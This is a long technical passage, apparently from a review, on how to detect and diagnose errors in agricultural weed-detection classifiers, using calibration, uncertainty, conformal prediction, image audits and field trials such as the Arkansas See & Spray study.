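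Their weaker detectors offer a rough substitute. The two that started at 6.0 and 4.1 on soybean both passed 60 after training on 25 images. They may have had hidden skills, but the new images could also have taught them much of the task. The cotton detector finished about 15 points ahead of the better of these two, which gives a crude estimate of what its closer source field contributed. That is well below the 80.0 that a reader might credit to existing capability. Shen and colleagues' classifier rose from 25.7% to 86.3% on seedlings after tuning on a few labels, and it too could have learned much of the task from them.

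In *A100*, Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on three million unlabelled farm images, then tuned it to recognise 44 crop diseases from 418 labelled images, fewer than ten per disease. It scored 86.1%. As a control, a network of the same design that had learned only from everyday images was tuned with the same labels and scored 83.9%. The farm images had therefore added about two percentage points, and the 86.1% alone does not prove that the first network had already learned a lot about plant disease before it was given labels. The test images came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so the comparison does not show how either network would do on a new farm.

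The answer depends on the choice of control. A network with random starting weights would probably learn almost nothing from 25 images, so nearly any pretrained classifier would count as capable by comparison. A network pretrained on everyday images is a stricter control and shows what training on the source field added. Shah and colleagues' wording favours the random start, since their definition applies wherever a capability came from. Reporting both comparisons would show how much the conclusion depends on the control.

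Another approach is to check whether tuning changed the features. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) did this in two ways for networks trained to adapt to new tasks from a few examples. It froze every layer but the last during adaptation, and it separately compared the networks' features before and after adaptation. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), the features barely changed on standard tests, so the networks were mostly reusing features they already had. Later research found that reuse may work less well when the new data differ from the training data, as they do on a new farm. A tester could run both checks on a tuned weed classifier.

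### When a few labels do not help

The cotton results show how hard a failed repair can be to interpret. One way to measure a repair is by how much of the gap it closes:

share of gap closed = (score after tuning − score before) / (score of a detector trained on the target − score before)

For soybean to cotton with 25 images, this is (9.4 − 7.5) / (37.4 − 7.5), or 6%. For cotton to soybean it is 117%. The 6% looks like a capability failure, but the cotton images are hard for all these detectors. A detector trained on the full cotton training set reached only 37.4, and the best result from any starting point was 43.2. The weeds may be too small in the frame, or the people who drew the boxes may have been inconsistent. Twenty-five images may also be too few to cover the variety in the full set, which has thousands.

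Further tests could separate these explanations. Having a second person label some of the same images would show how much the labels disagree. If closer photographs of the same plants raised the score, the likely problem would be that the plants were too small in the original images. Tuning on 50, 100 and 400 images would show whether the score starts to climb once there are enough examples.

An older experiment shows why it is worth trying several numbers of labelled images. *Real-time Semantic Segmentation of Crop and Weed for Precision Agriculture Robots* (2017) retrained crop-and-weed networks on 10 to 100 labelled images from new fields in Zurich and Stuttgart. A network that received only the colour image needed about 100 images to match what a version with extra input channels achieved with 10. Someone who stopped at 10 could have concluded that the colour-only network lacked the capability,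 when it only needed more images.

### Combining tuning with the cue-conflict test

Tuning can show whether a classifier can do the task after training on a few labels, but not which target it had learned before tuning. The same labels could repair a classifier that relied on plant size or one whose scores had shifted under a new camera. The cue-conflict test can distinguish the two, because only the classifier that relied on size would have made most of its errors on large weeds and small crop plants.

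A classifier can also follow a proxy cue perfectly and still not be fixable with new weights in the last layer. The networks that followed the digit, for example, could not reliably tell cars from trucks. They had learned the wrong target and also lacked the features for the right one, which makes this a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

Tuning changes the classifier, so the tester should first run the cue-conflict test on the original, then tune a copy and a control on the same labels. Repeating the cue-conflict test on the tuned copy shows whether it still follows the proxy. In the table below, a repair counts only if the tuned copy performs much better than the control. If the control does just as well, the new labels probably taught the task. The result is then little evidence of what the classifier could do before, though the farmer can still use the tuned model.

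| | A few labels repair the classifier | A few labels do not repair it |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors follow a proxy cue** | Probably goal misgeneralization, if the original labels were correct. Retrain the last layer on equal numbers of ordinary plants and conflict cases. | Probably a wrong cue with no usable alternative. Retrain the whole model on many more conflict cases, or start from a model with better features. |
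| **Errors follow no cue tested** | The capability is within reach, but the scores may have shifted or the classifier may follow an untested cue. Adjust the sensitivity setting or keep the tuned model, and test other cues. | Probably a capability failure, once someone has ruled out bad labels and too few examples. Improve the camera, lighting or distance, and collect more varied training images. |

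## Which failures can the robot detect on its own?

Cue-conflict tests and few-label tuning both need someone who knows which plants are weeds. A robot working on a new farm has only its images, its scores and a record of what it treated. Software can turn these into several warning signals, but most respond to images that are hard to read or unlike the training images. They are therefore better at detecting capability failures than at detecting a classifier that competently follows the wrong cue.

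### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually turns its raw scores z into probabilities with the *softmax* formula:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*. The simplest monitor averages the confidence over a field and warns the operator if the average is well below its level on the training farm.

This works only if confidence follows accuracy. A classifier is *calibrated* if it is right about 80% of the plants it labels with 80% confidence, and so on for every level. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far it falls short. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps:

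ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a classifier labels 50 plants with 90% confidence and 50 with 70%. On the training farm it gets 45 and 35 of them right, so its ECE is 0. On a new farm it gives the same confidences but gets only 35 and 30 right:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.15

Accuracy has dropped from 80% to 65%, but average confidence is 80% on both farms, so the monitor gives no warning. The robot cannot calculate its ECE on the new farm either, because that requires correct labels.

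A useless classifier can also have a low ECE, as Farag, Hoxha and colleagues point out in *ST-LoRA* (2026). In a field with equal numbers of crop plants and weeds, a classifier that guessed at random and always reported 50% confidence would have an ECE of about 0. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of labelling by language models, notes that a low ECE does not show that the reference answers are correct. A weeding robot could be perfectly calibrated against faulty labels, so ECE cannot reveal a specification error.

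### An unseen maize field

*Dropout* switches off a random part of a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but in *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on afterwards, run each image through the network several times and average the answers. *WeedsGalore* tested this on drone images of maize near Potsdam, with five runs per image. The researchers measured uncertainty by the *entropy* of the averaged probabilities:

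entropy = −Σ p_c · ln(p_c)

With three classes (soil, crop and weed), entropy is 1.10 when all are equally likely and 0.11 when one has a probability of 98% and the others 1% each.

They compared this probabilistic network with an ordinary one, first in the field that supplied the training images, then in a nearby field a year later, at later growth stages. The figures for the first field are for images with two extra infrared bands.

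| | Ordinary network | Probabilistic network |
|---|---|---|
| Home field, crop overlap (IoU) | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| Home field, weed overlap (IoU) | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Home field, ECE | 0.0048 | 0.0018 |
| Unseen field, crop overlap (IoU) | 35.7% | 50.4% |
| Unseen field, weed overlap (IoU) | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| Unseen field, ECE | 0.129 | 0.089 |

The ordinary network tended to mistake soil, plant shadows and parts of maize leaves for weeds. The probabilistic network handled these better and was also better calibrated. But in the unseen field, where a farmer would most need to rely on its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was still at least 20 times as high as in the training field.

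Weeds completely covered the half of the unseen field that had received no herbicide. The probabilistic network missed many maize plants there, but its uncertainty was very high. The researchers suggest that a machine could hold its spray in such places. This looks like a capability failure that the robot could notice. However, the evidence is a set of sample maps, with no count of how many errors an alarm would catch, and the accuracy figures come from six labelled patches covering 90 square metres.

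Dropout does not always help. On sweet pepper images, Farag and colleagues measured an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0049 both with and without dropout. Its effect also depends on which layers use it. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a satellite crop classifier that had dropout only in its final part. Individual runs agreed with the ordinary prediction on 98.2% to 99.6% of pixels. All the runs shared the same features, so their agreement gives only a lower bound on the model's uncertainty.

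### Uncertainty from a single run

*Evidential deep learning* needs only one run per image, which suits a robot with limited computing power. For each pixel, the network produces a number α for every class, which grows with the evidence for that class. With three classes, the uncertainty is:

u = 3 / (α_soil + α_crop + α_weed)

With no evidence, each α is 1 and u is 1. If the α values are 1, 27 and 2, u is 0.1 and the network labels the pixel "crop".

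Roggiolani and colleagues used this to find weeds that their network had labelled as sugar beet. The network had learned from automatic, row-based labels that included few weeds, so it was usually least certain about weeds. Their software marks a pixel as uncertain if its u is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest values in that image. If uncertain pixels fill enough of the box around a supposed crop plant (a quarter, for a square box), the software relabels those pixels as "weed".

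The correction raised the overlap score for weeds from 21.0% to 22.7% and lowered the score for crops from 88.8% to 88.6%. When the researchers applied the correction to a network trained on labels from an older method, the weed score fell from 11.2% to 8.1% and the crop score from 54.6% to 27.2%. They blame the drops on the older method's inconsistent labels, which marked every plant off the main row as a weed.

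Even with good labels, the rule treats an uncertain plant as a weed, when on a new farm it might be an unfamiliar crop variety. The threshold also adapts to each image, so it cannot be used to detect that a whole field looks unusual. Roggiolani and colleagues tested unseen fields, where the mean overlap score rose by up to 17.6 points, but they used an ordinary network tuned on automatic labels, so their result does not show how well evidential uncertainty works on new fields.

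### Disagreement among models

An *ensemble* is a group of models that label the same image. A monitor can measure their disagreement as:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Suppose two models both give a plant a 50% chance of being a weed. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each model's own prediction, so the disagreement is 0. If one model is instead 99% sure of "weed" and the other 99% sure of "crop", the average prediction is still 50%, but each model's own entropy is 0.06 and the disagreement is 0.63. The average prediction's entropy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

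Farag and colleagues tested ensembles on cauliflower and sweet pepper. Their single models were overconfident, and averaging the members' predictions reduced this, because the average is almost always less extreme than the most confident member's prediction. They attribute the limited gain to the members being too similar, since the members were copies saved at different points in one training run. On artificially corrupted cauliflower images, ensembles were better calibrated when their members had trained on differently rotated and flipped images.

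Disagreement between models can also reveal that one of them learned the wrong cue. In the maze experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, agents that differed only in their random seed learned to follow different colour channels. If one weed classifier learned row position and another learned leaf shape, they would agree on most plants in fields like those they were trained on, but confidently disagree about a weed in the crop row. An operator could look for disagreements that cluster in the rows. But if every model learned row position, they would all agree on the wrong answer. This is likely when they share training images and row position is the easiest cue to learn.

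### Images unlike the training data

Another kind of monitor measures how far an image lies from the training images. It compares the lists of features that the network extracts, for example by *cosine distance*:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the feature lists of two images. The monitor averages an image's distances to the nearest few training images and raises an alarm when the average is large.

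*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Devesh Shah, 2026) compared signals for detecting unfamiliar images, using a classifier for apple leaf diseases. The unfamiliar images showed flowers, cars and textures. Each signal was scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier diagnosed one flower with near certainty, and low confidence was a poor alarm for flowers in general, with an AUROC of 0.415 in the paper's results table and 0.58 in its discussion. Distance to the five nearest training images, measured with the same network's features, reached 0.81, so those features separated flowers from familiar images better than the network's confidence did.

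Part of the reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Raw scores of 12 and 10 give the same 88% confidence as scores of 2 and 0. *Energy* keeps the overall size:

E = −ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

The energy is −12.1 for the larger pair of scores and −2.1 for the smaller pair, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Energy did no better than confidence with the original apple network. After the network was trained further with 1,600 unrelated pictures as examples of unfamiliar images, energy had an AUROC of 0.95 on flowers, while accuracy on the diseases fell by about one point. Shen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.958 for energy with their weed classifier.

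A distance alarm might have caught the parked car that Schrag and colleagues' models labelled as the weed dock. A grass that isn't on the classifier's list but closely resembles one that is would be harder to catch. Look-alike grasses are among the species that Shen and colleagues' model most often confuses. False alarms are also likely, since red soil, for example, may be new to a classifier without affecting its decisions.

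### Ten new farms

The most realistic test of these signals on weeds comes from Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*. Some of the researchers work for EXXACT Robotics, a French sprayer company. They used *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single label with a set of plausible ones. In its simplest form it has three steps:

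1. For each labelled weed in a calibration set, calculate 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for "weed".
2. Find the value q that 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new image, include "weed" in the set if 1 − p is no greater than q, and treat the other classes in the same way.

If q is 0.8, an image with a 30% probability of "weed" still gets that label, perhaps alongside "corn". The sprayer treats every image whose set contains "weed", so it should reach at least 90% of the weeds, provided the new images resemble the calibration images. Melki and colleagues used a more elaborate score than 1 − p but followed the same steps.

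The system was calibrated on one group of European farms and tested on ten others. It covered 90% of the weeds on average, but this varied between farms. Five of the ten are shown here.

| New farm | Weeds covered | Average set size | Sets with one label | Images with weeds | Images sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 7 | 90% | 1.11 | 90% | 22% | 46% |
| Farm 10 | 92% | 1.20 | 82% | 27% | 39% |
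| Farm 5 | 94% | 1.38 | 67% | 24% | 69% |
| Farm 20 | 78% | 1.35 | 71% | 17% | 39% |
| Farm 23 | 85% | 1.39 | 66% | 27% | 43% |

A large set means that the classifier could not narrow down the answer. Farms 5, 20 and 23 had the largest sets of the ten farms. Farms 20 and 23 missed the most weeds, while on Farm 5 only 32% of the sprayed images contained weeds, the lowest share of any farm. Set size could therefore be used to identify the farms with problems, but not to distinguish a farm with many missed weeds from one with many false treatments. Farm 20's sets were slightly smaller than Farm 5's, although it missed almost four times as large a share of its weeds.

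The published set sizes also seem to be averages over images that contained weeds. A robot could not select those images without labels, and averages over all images might be less informative.

The 90% guarantee does not apply on a farm that differs too much from the calibration farms. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states more generally that after such a shift, someone must either measure the coverage with new labels or justify it with a further assumption. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* found that a change of dataset weakened this kind of control in street scenes.

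### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the error rate itself. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models into a score for each image and uses the share of scores below a threshold as the estimate. In the usual version of this approach, developers set the threshold on labelled images so that the share below it equals the known error rate. If the classifier got 6% of plants wrong on the home farm and 6% scored below 0.6, the threshold is 0.6. If 30% score below 0.6 on a new farm, the estimated error rate there is 30%.

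An error estimate based on the robot's scores could work well if dust lowered the scores of the plants that the robot got wrong. It would fail if a robot such as Robot A scored in-row weeds as highly as ordinary crop plants, because the estimate would stay near 6% while the true error rate rose to 30%.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) adds a second measure, *dispersity*, which is how evenly the network spreads its predictions over the classes. A network that confidently labelled a whole field "soil" would have very low dispersity. A weeding company would have to allow for clean fields, where a correct classifier also finds few weeds. Both methods come from general image recognition, not from farming.

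### Comparing the treatment rate with past passes

A robot also knows how much it has treated. An alarm could compare the latest treatment rate with earlier ones:

z = (latest rate − average past rate) / standard deviation of past rates

If a sprayer treated 26%, 24%, 28%, 22% and 25% of a field on past passes, the average is 25% and the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. A rate of 40% is 6.7 standard deviations above the average, which is worth investigating. The cause might be a fault that makes the machine spray everything, or rain that brought up more weeds. A rate near zero could mean a clean field or a dirty lens.

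A normal spraying rate is only weak evidence that a robot is treating the right plants. Farms 10 and 20 in the table both had 39% of their images sprayed, but the system covered 92% of the weeds on one and 78% on the other. Melki and colleagues note that even when the sprayed share is close to the true share of weeds, the spray may have gone to the wrong places. In the invented test, 200 of the 400 plants were weeds. Robot A treated 197 plants and Robot B treated 202, but A made 187 errors and B made 124.

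### Why a wrong cue is harder to notice

Blur, strange soil and unknown species change the image itself, so they can lower the classifier's confidence or increase the image's distance from the training data. A weed in the crop row may do neither, because its leaves and the row may both be familiar and clearly visible, and only their combination rare. If the classifier's features mostly encode row position, the weed will even be close to the crop plants when distance is measured with those features. Features from a separate, general-purpose network might reveal the difference.

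A classifier that combines cues may give some warning. Suppose it adds two cues, each positive for crop and negative for weed, with a weight of 3 for row position and 1 for leaf shape. A crop plant in the row scores 3 + 1 = +4, which a logistic function converts to 98% confidence. A weed in the row scores 3 − 1 = +2, or 88% confidence in the wrong label. But a classifier with the weights reversed would score the same weed 1 − 3 = −2 and be 88% confident in the right label. The robot can therefore infer from the lower confidence that the cues conflict, but not whether the classifier followed the wrong one.

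Capability failures can also go unnoticed. In *WeedsGalore*, the network trained on another maize dataset marked no vegetation and labelled nearly everything "soil". About half the ground was soil, and the network's ECE, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.515, so it must have been almost certain about all of it. A network's confidence on a new farm is therefore not enough to prove or rule out a capability failure.

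### Monitoring how much a cue matters

To detect reliance on wrong cues, a monitor would have to measure how strongly the robot's decisions depend on a particular cue. The system proposed below has not been field-tested.

The cheapest version records each plant's distance from the crop row. Roggiolani and colleagues use a suitable formula when they generate labels:

distance = |x · cos θ + y · sin θ − r|

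Here x and y give the plant's position in the image, and r and θ describe the line of the row. The software would plot the share of plants treated at each distance from the row and compare the curve with the one from the training farm. However, an unchanged curve is reassuring only if the weeds have not moved, which the robot cannot determine without labels. If weeds have spread into the rows, a good classifier's curve should change, while a row-following classifier's should stay the same.

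A better version would automate the test suggested for Robot A, which hides the row by covering the neighbouring plants. For a sample of plants, the software would count how many decisions changed when the neighbours were hidden, rather than how many were wrong. This needs no labels, because hiding a plant's neighbours does not change whether it is a weed or a crop plant. The table shows this test applied to the two classifiers from the previous example, with row position contributing 0 once the row is hidden.

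| Plant | 3 points for row, 1 for leaves | 1 point for row, 3 for leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Crop in row | +4 becomes +1, still "crop" | +4 becomes +3, still "crop" |
| Weed in row | +2 becomes −1, changes to "weed" | −2 becomes −3, still "weed" |
| Crop off row | −2 becomes +1, changes to "crop" | +2 becomes +3, still "crop" |
| Weed off row | −4 becomes −1, still "weed" | −4 becomes −3, still "weed" |

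When the row is hidden, the classifier that relies mainly on the row changes its decision only in conflict cases. If these make up 2% of plants on the training farm and 30% on the new one, the share of changed decisions rises from 2% to 30%. The classifier that relies mainly on leaves changes no decisions on either farm. A classifier that used only row position would give every plant a score of 0 once the row was hidden, so the test would expose it before it left the training farm.

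The scores after editing could also help distinguish the two failures. A clear switch to the opposite label suggests that the classifier could read the leaves, while a score close to 0 suggests that it could not or had never learned to.

The same approach could test other cues, by enlarging or shrinking the plant or lightening its shadow. The edits themselves might confuse the classifier, so the software should also cover similar areas of bare soil and subtract the resulting changes. Developers would have to set a different alarm level for machines that use row position by design, like the image-sequence network of Lottes and colleagues. The extra runs take computing power, but the robot could do them on saved images after the pass and flag the plants whose labels changed for a person to check. The test would still miss any cue that nobody had thought to edit.

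## Which failures show up only when people check the field?

A robot that confidently follows the wrong cue may give no warning, so someone has to check its decisions against the plants. People can label some of the robot's images, walk the field, count the crop plants, leave strips for comparison or test the soil for weed seeds. These checks take anywhere from hours to years, and most of them reveal errors but not their cause.

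### Labelling a sample of images

In an *image audit*, the robot saves its images and decisions, and a person labels a sample of the plants without seeing what the robot decided. This finds both escapes and false treatments within days. The sample has to come from all the plants in the images, because an auditor who checks only treated plants will find false treatments but no escapes. The audit cannot show whether the spray or laser hit its target, and it misses weeds hidden under crop leaves.

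If an error affects a share p of the plants, the chance of finding at least one example among n randomly chosen plants is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of plants, an auditor has to check 299 plants to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same arithmetic helps when the auditor finds no errors. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons the rule that if something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. After 300 plants without an error, the true error rate is unlikely to be above 1%. Both calculations assume that the plants are independent, so 300 plants from three photographs would be much weaker evidence than 300 from all over the field.

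Labelling 300 plants is affordable. If each plant took two minutes, the whole audit would take 10 hours.

### Choosing which plants to audit

Finding an error is easier than recognising what caused it. In the invented example, Robot A sorted plants by their position in the row and got 4.5% of ordinary plants and 89% of conflict cases wrong. Conflict cases made up 2% of the plants on its home farm. Two audits there would find roughly this:

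| | 300 random plants | 60 chosen conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 294 | 0 |
| Errors among them | 13 | – |
| Conflict cases | 6 | 60 |
| Errors among them | 5 | 53 |

The random audit gives an overall error rate of 6%, which the company might accept. Five of the 18 errors come from the row cue, but the auditor could easily miss this without a record of each plant's position. Even with that record, 5 errors in 6 plants are consistent with a true error rate from about 36% to over 99%. With 53 errors in 60 plants, the range narrows to about 77% to 95%.

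Conflict cases made up 30% of the plants on the new farm, so a random audit of 300 plants would include about 90 conflict cases and 80 errors. The pattern would be easy to see, but by then the robot would already have treated the field.

Robot A labels most in-row weeds "crop", so the auditor cannot use its labels to find them, and someone has to look along the rows. Conflict cases make up 2% of plants, so finding 60 by random search would mean checking about 3,000 plants.

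Chosen cases also distort the overall error rate. Suppose the auditor labels 240 ordinary plants and 60 conflict cases, and finds 11 and 53 errors. Simply adding them up gives 64 errors in 300, or 21%. The auditor should instead weight each group by its share of the field:

0.98 × 11/240 + 0.02 × 53/60 ≈ 6.3%

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) use this kind of grouping, but within each group they sample more heavily where the classifier's scores suggest an error, then correct for the uneven sampling. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, random sampling with 100 labels had about nine times the mean squared error of their method. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but combining it with grouping did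 better.

The method would help less with Robot A if the auditor relied only on the robot's scores, because high confidence about in-row weeds would leave fewer of them in the sample. Grouping plants by their distance from the row avoids this problem, but someone must first suspect that row position matters.

### Walking the field after a pass

*Scouting* means walking the field to look for weeds and crop damage. *Weed Scouting and Mapping*, from the American weed-management network GROW, recommends doing this seven to ten days after any treatment. The timing is a compromise between checking too early and too late. Dye shows on the same day which plants the spray reached, but not whether they will die. *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*, from Science Societies, reports weed control at 21 days, when some of the weeds may have come up after the spraying.

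It helps to check the same points more than once. In the Pennsylvania soybean trials that Temple describes, John Wallace's team checked the weeds five days after spraying and again before harvest. The targeted strips had more escapes than the fully sprayed ones, but very few had grown through the soybean leaves, so a farmer looking across the top of the crop would have seen little wrong. Most were 5 to 10 centimetres tall, but they were still producing some seed.

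A weed may survive for reasons other than a classifier error. The herbicide may have failed to kill it, or the machine may be designed to leave it, as blade weeders leave weeds close to the crop. Smith notes in *Automated Weeders* that lettuce growers normally send in a hand-weeding crew afterwards. If the crew recorded where it found weeds, the grower would get a scouting report with little extra work.

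The pattern of surviving weeds can narrow down the cause. Streaks suggest clogged nozzles or poor overlap between passes, according to AgWeb's *Did Your Herbicide Pass Work?*. Survivors concentrated in the crop rows could mean that the classifier relies on row position, that the weeds were hidden, or that a blade kept a safe distance from the crop. If one species survives, the camera may have missed it or the treatment may not suit it. In the Rutgers trials, the laser was less consistent against purslane and annual grasses than against upright broadleaf weeds. A scout who found living grass after such a treatment couldn't tell from that alone whether the cameras had missed it or the laser had failed to kill it.

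### Counting the crop

A sprayer using a selective herbicide can spray crop plants by mistake all season without a scout noticing, because the plants normally survive. The mistake shows up in the audit images, in dye on the crop leaves and perhaps in a larger sprayed area. However, spray aimed at a neighbouring weed can also leave dye on the crop.

The same mistake is much more visible with a non-selective herbicide, a blade or a laser, because these injure or kill the plant. But a gap in the row may also mean that a seed never came up, so people count the crop plants along a marked length of row before and after the machine passes. This is called a *stand count*.

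In *2015 Evaluation of intelligent cultivators for use in lettuce production*, Smith and Love tested two blade weeders in four commercial fields, with hand-weeded strips for comparison. On average, the machines reduced the number of lettuces by 5.6%. Smith and Love suggest that the knives may have opened or closed at the wrong time because the plants were small. In one field the tractor could not hold a steady speed, which may also have contributed. The count alone does not show whether a machine mistook a lettuce for a weed or recognised it and cut it by accident.

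In *The reduction of chemical inputs by ultra-precise smart spot sprayer technology*, Anne, Gasser and colleagues (2024) report that strong crop damage in a spinach trial of the ARA sprayer led them to judge its spinach model inadequate. They call for both better recognition of spinach and more precise spraying, so here too the damage alone did not establish a single cause. Three of the four researchers worked for Ecorobotix, the sprayer's maker.

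### Strips for comparison

Spraying one strip in full shows how well the herbicide works when the machine does not have to choose its targets. If weeds survive in both that strip and the targeted strip, the herbicide is probably at fault. If they survive only in the targeted strip, the cause is the image model, the threshold or the aim. A second targeted strip at the highest sensitivity would help show whether the threshold is the cause.

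An untreated strip shows how the crop and weeds would have done without treatment. Anne and colleagues used both kinds of strip in onions, along with two versions of ARA spraying. The fully sprayed plots had 15% fewer onions than the untreated plots, while the ARA plots had about as many as the untreated plots. Without the untreated strips, the researchers could have seen that full spraying left fewer onions than ARA spraying, but not that the herbicide programme had thinned the crop.

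In their sugar beet trial, Anne and colleagues found that weed control averaged 90.3% with the ARA and 98.8% when they sprayed the same herbicides everywhere. They could measure this gap by comparing strips, but they could not tell how much of it came from missed weeds and how much from a weaker herbicide effect, because they could not follow each weed. Staking and dyeing some weeds in each strip would have helped them separate the two causes.

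Weeds in untreated strips compete with the crop and set seed. A farmer can limit this by keeping the strips short and pulling the weeds before they mature.

### Three years of See & Spray in Arkansas

Some damage takes years to appear. For *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray* (2025), Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues followed the same soybean plots in Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024. Every plot, eight rows wide and 67 metres long, got a whole-area herbicide treatment at planting and two more sprayings during the season. For the later two, six plots got whole-area spraying, six got targeted spraying at the highest sensitivity, and six got targeted spraying at the lowest.

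The researchers added dye to find missed weeds and counted the Palmer amaranth plants that were reproducing at harvest. To measure the *seed bank*, the store of living weed seeds in the soil, they took 20 small soil cores from each plot at the start and end of the trial. They spread part of the soil in greenhouse trays, counted and pulled the seedlings for four weeks, froze the trays for two weeks to prompt more seeds to sprout, and repeated the cycle. Four cycles take about six months.

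| | Whole area sprayed | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first spraying | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second spraying | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Palmer amaranth at harvest, per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Seed bank in 2022, per square metre | 780 | 569 | 634 |
| Seed bank in 2024, per square metre | 1,563 | 1,645 | 2,880 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

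In the university's news release, *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, Lovett (2025) gives the herbicide savings as 43 to 59%. Lovett also states that the low setting increased the seed bank by 280% a year, which does not fit the soil counts. At that rate, the seed bank would have grown to about 55 times its original size over three seasons, but it grew to about 4.5 times, or 66% a year. The 280% is closer to the growth in the weeds above ground, which Avent and colleagues put at an average of 262% a year, from 867 weeds per hectare to 2,870 and then 11,300. Elsewhere in the release, Lovett applies the 280% to the pigweed population.

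The seed bank also roughly doubled in the fully sprayed plots, and the researchers could not rule out seed spreading between plots. But the seed bank ended significantly larger at the lowest sensitivity than under either of the other treatments.

The low sensitivity setting caused the increase in weeds. Both targeted treatments used the same image model each year, and weeds did not increase significantly at the highest sensitivity. The low setting seems to have led to more weeds in two ways. Pigweeds that the first spraying missed were too large for the second one to kill. The sprays also contained residual herbicides, so unsprayed ground lost their protection against new weeds. Even excluding the weeds missed the first time, the low-sensitivity plots averaged 4,310 weeds per hectare at the second spraying, compared with 989 at the highest setting. Some of those extra weeds probably came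 from the growing seed bank.

The low-sensitivity setting controlled weeds worst, but a farmer who judged the settings by yield or cost would have chosen it. Its plots yielded 6% more than the fully sprayed ones and had the lowest spraying costs. Avent and colleagues suggest that the soybeans may have grown better because less herbicide reached them. If so, mistakenly spraying a crop with a selective herbicide slightly reduces its growth, which no scout would see. The United Soybean Board and John Deere's subsidiary Blue River funded the trial.

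### How a small escape rate adds up

A weed population can grow even if the machine catches nearly every plant. As a rough model:

growth factor = escape rate × seeds per escaped weed × share of seeds that become weeds the next year

Suppose each escaped pigweed sheds 100,000 seeds, and one seed in 1,000 becomes a weed present at the next year's spraying. With an escape rate of 1%, the growth factor is 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the population stays level. A recall of 97% would look excellent in an image test, but it means 3% of weeds escape, so the population triples every year and 1,000 weeds per hectare become 27,000 in three years.

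The model leaves out crowding and older seeds in the soil, but its seed count is plausible. *Effect of Palmer amaranth (Amaranthus palmeri) time of emergence* reports that a plant without competition from rice could produce 540,000 seeds. Plants that came up three and a half weeks after the rice still produced enough seeds to replenish the seed bank, so weeds that emerge after the machine has passed matter too.

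Norsworthy, Griffith and colleagues studied the effects of a single escaped plant in *In-Field Movement of Glyphosate-Resistant Palmer Amaranth* (2014). They put 20,000 seeds in a one-square-metre circle in cotton fields to represent the seeds that would survive from one female plant (Illinois Extension, *New Weed Science Article Supports Zero Tolerance Strategy*, 2014). They concluded that the results supported letting no Palmer amaranth escape. The farmers' guide by Avent and colleagues is less strict but recommends at least the high sensitivity setting for pigweed.

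### Can weeds evolve to escape the machine?

Surviving weeds produce the next generation, so a machine that keeps missing the same kind of weed could make that kind more common. Williams, in *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry*, describes research concluding that hand weeding had this effect in rice fields, driving a weed to look like rice. McElroy, in *Vavilovian Mimicry*, writes that such mimicry requires a crop, a weed that resembles it, and an operator that tells them apart, which could be a machine.

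Guy Coleman tested this with an algorithm in a University of Sydney thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024). After two generations of selection for plants that resembled wheat, annual ryegrass had become more wheat-like, with a *heritability* (h²) of 0.43. Heritability determines how much of the parents' difference passes to their offspring:

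change in the next generation = h² × (average of the parents − average of the population)

If the population averaged 20 on a scale of resemblance to wheat and the surviving parents averaged 40, their offspring should average about 20 + 0.43 × 20 = 28.6.

These greenhouse experiments do not show how quickly ryegrass would change in a field. In GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, Coleman argues that machines will weed much larger areas, and more often, than the hand weeders who changed barnyardgrass. Eugene Law of Ohio State University replies that machines can also use infrared and other light people cannot see, so they might still detect a weed that looks like the crop to a person. Coleman recommends combining weed control methods, but warns that a hoe and a sprayer guided by the same algorithm would spare the same weeds.

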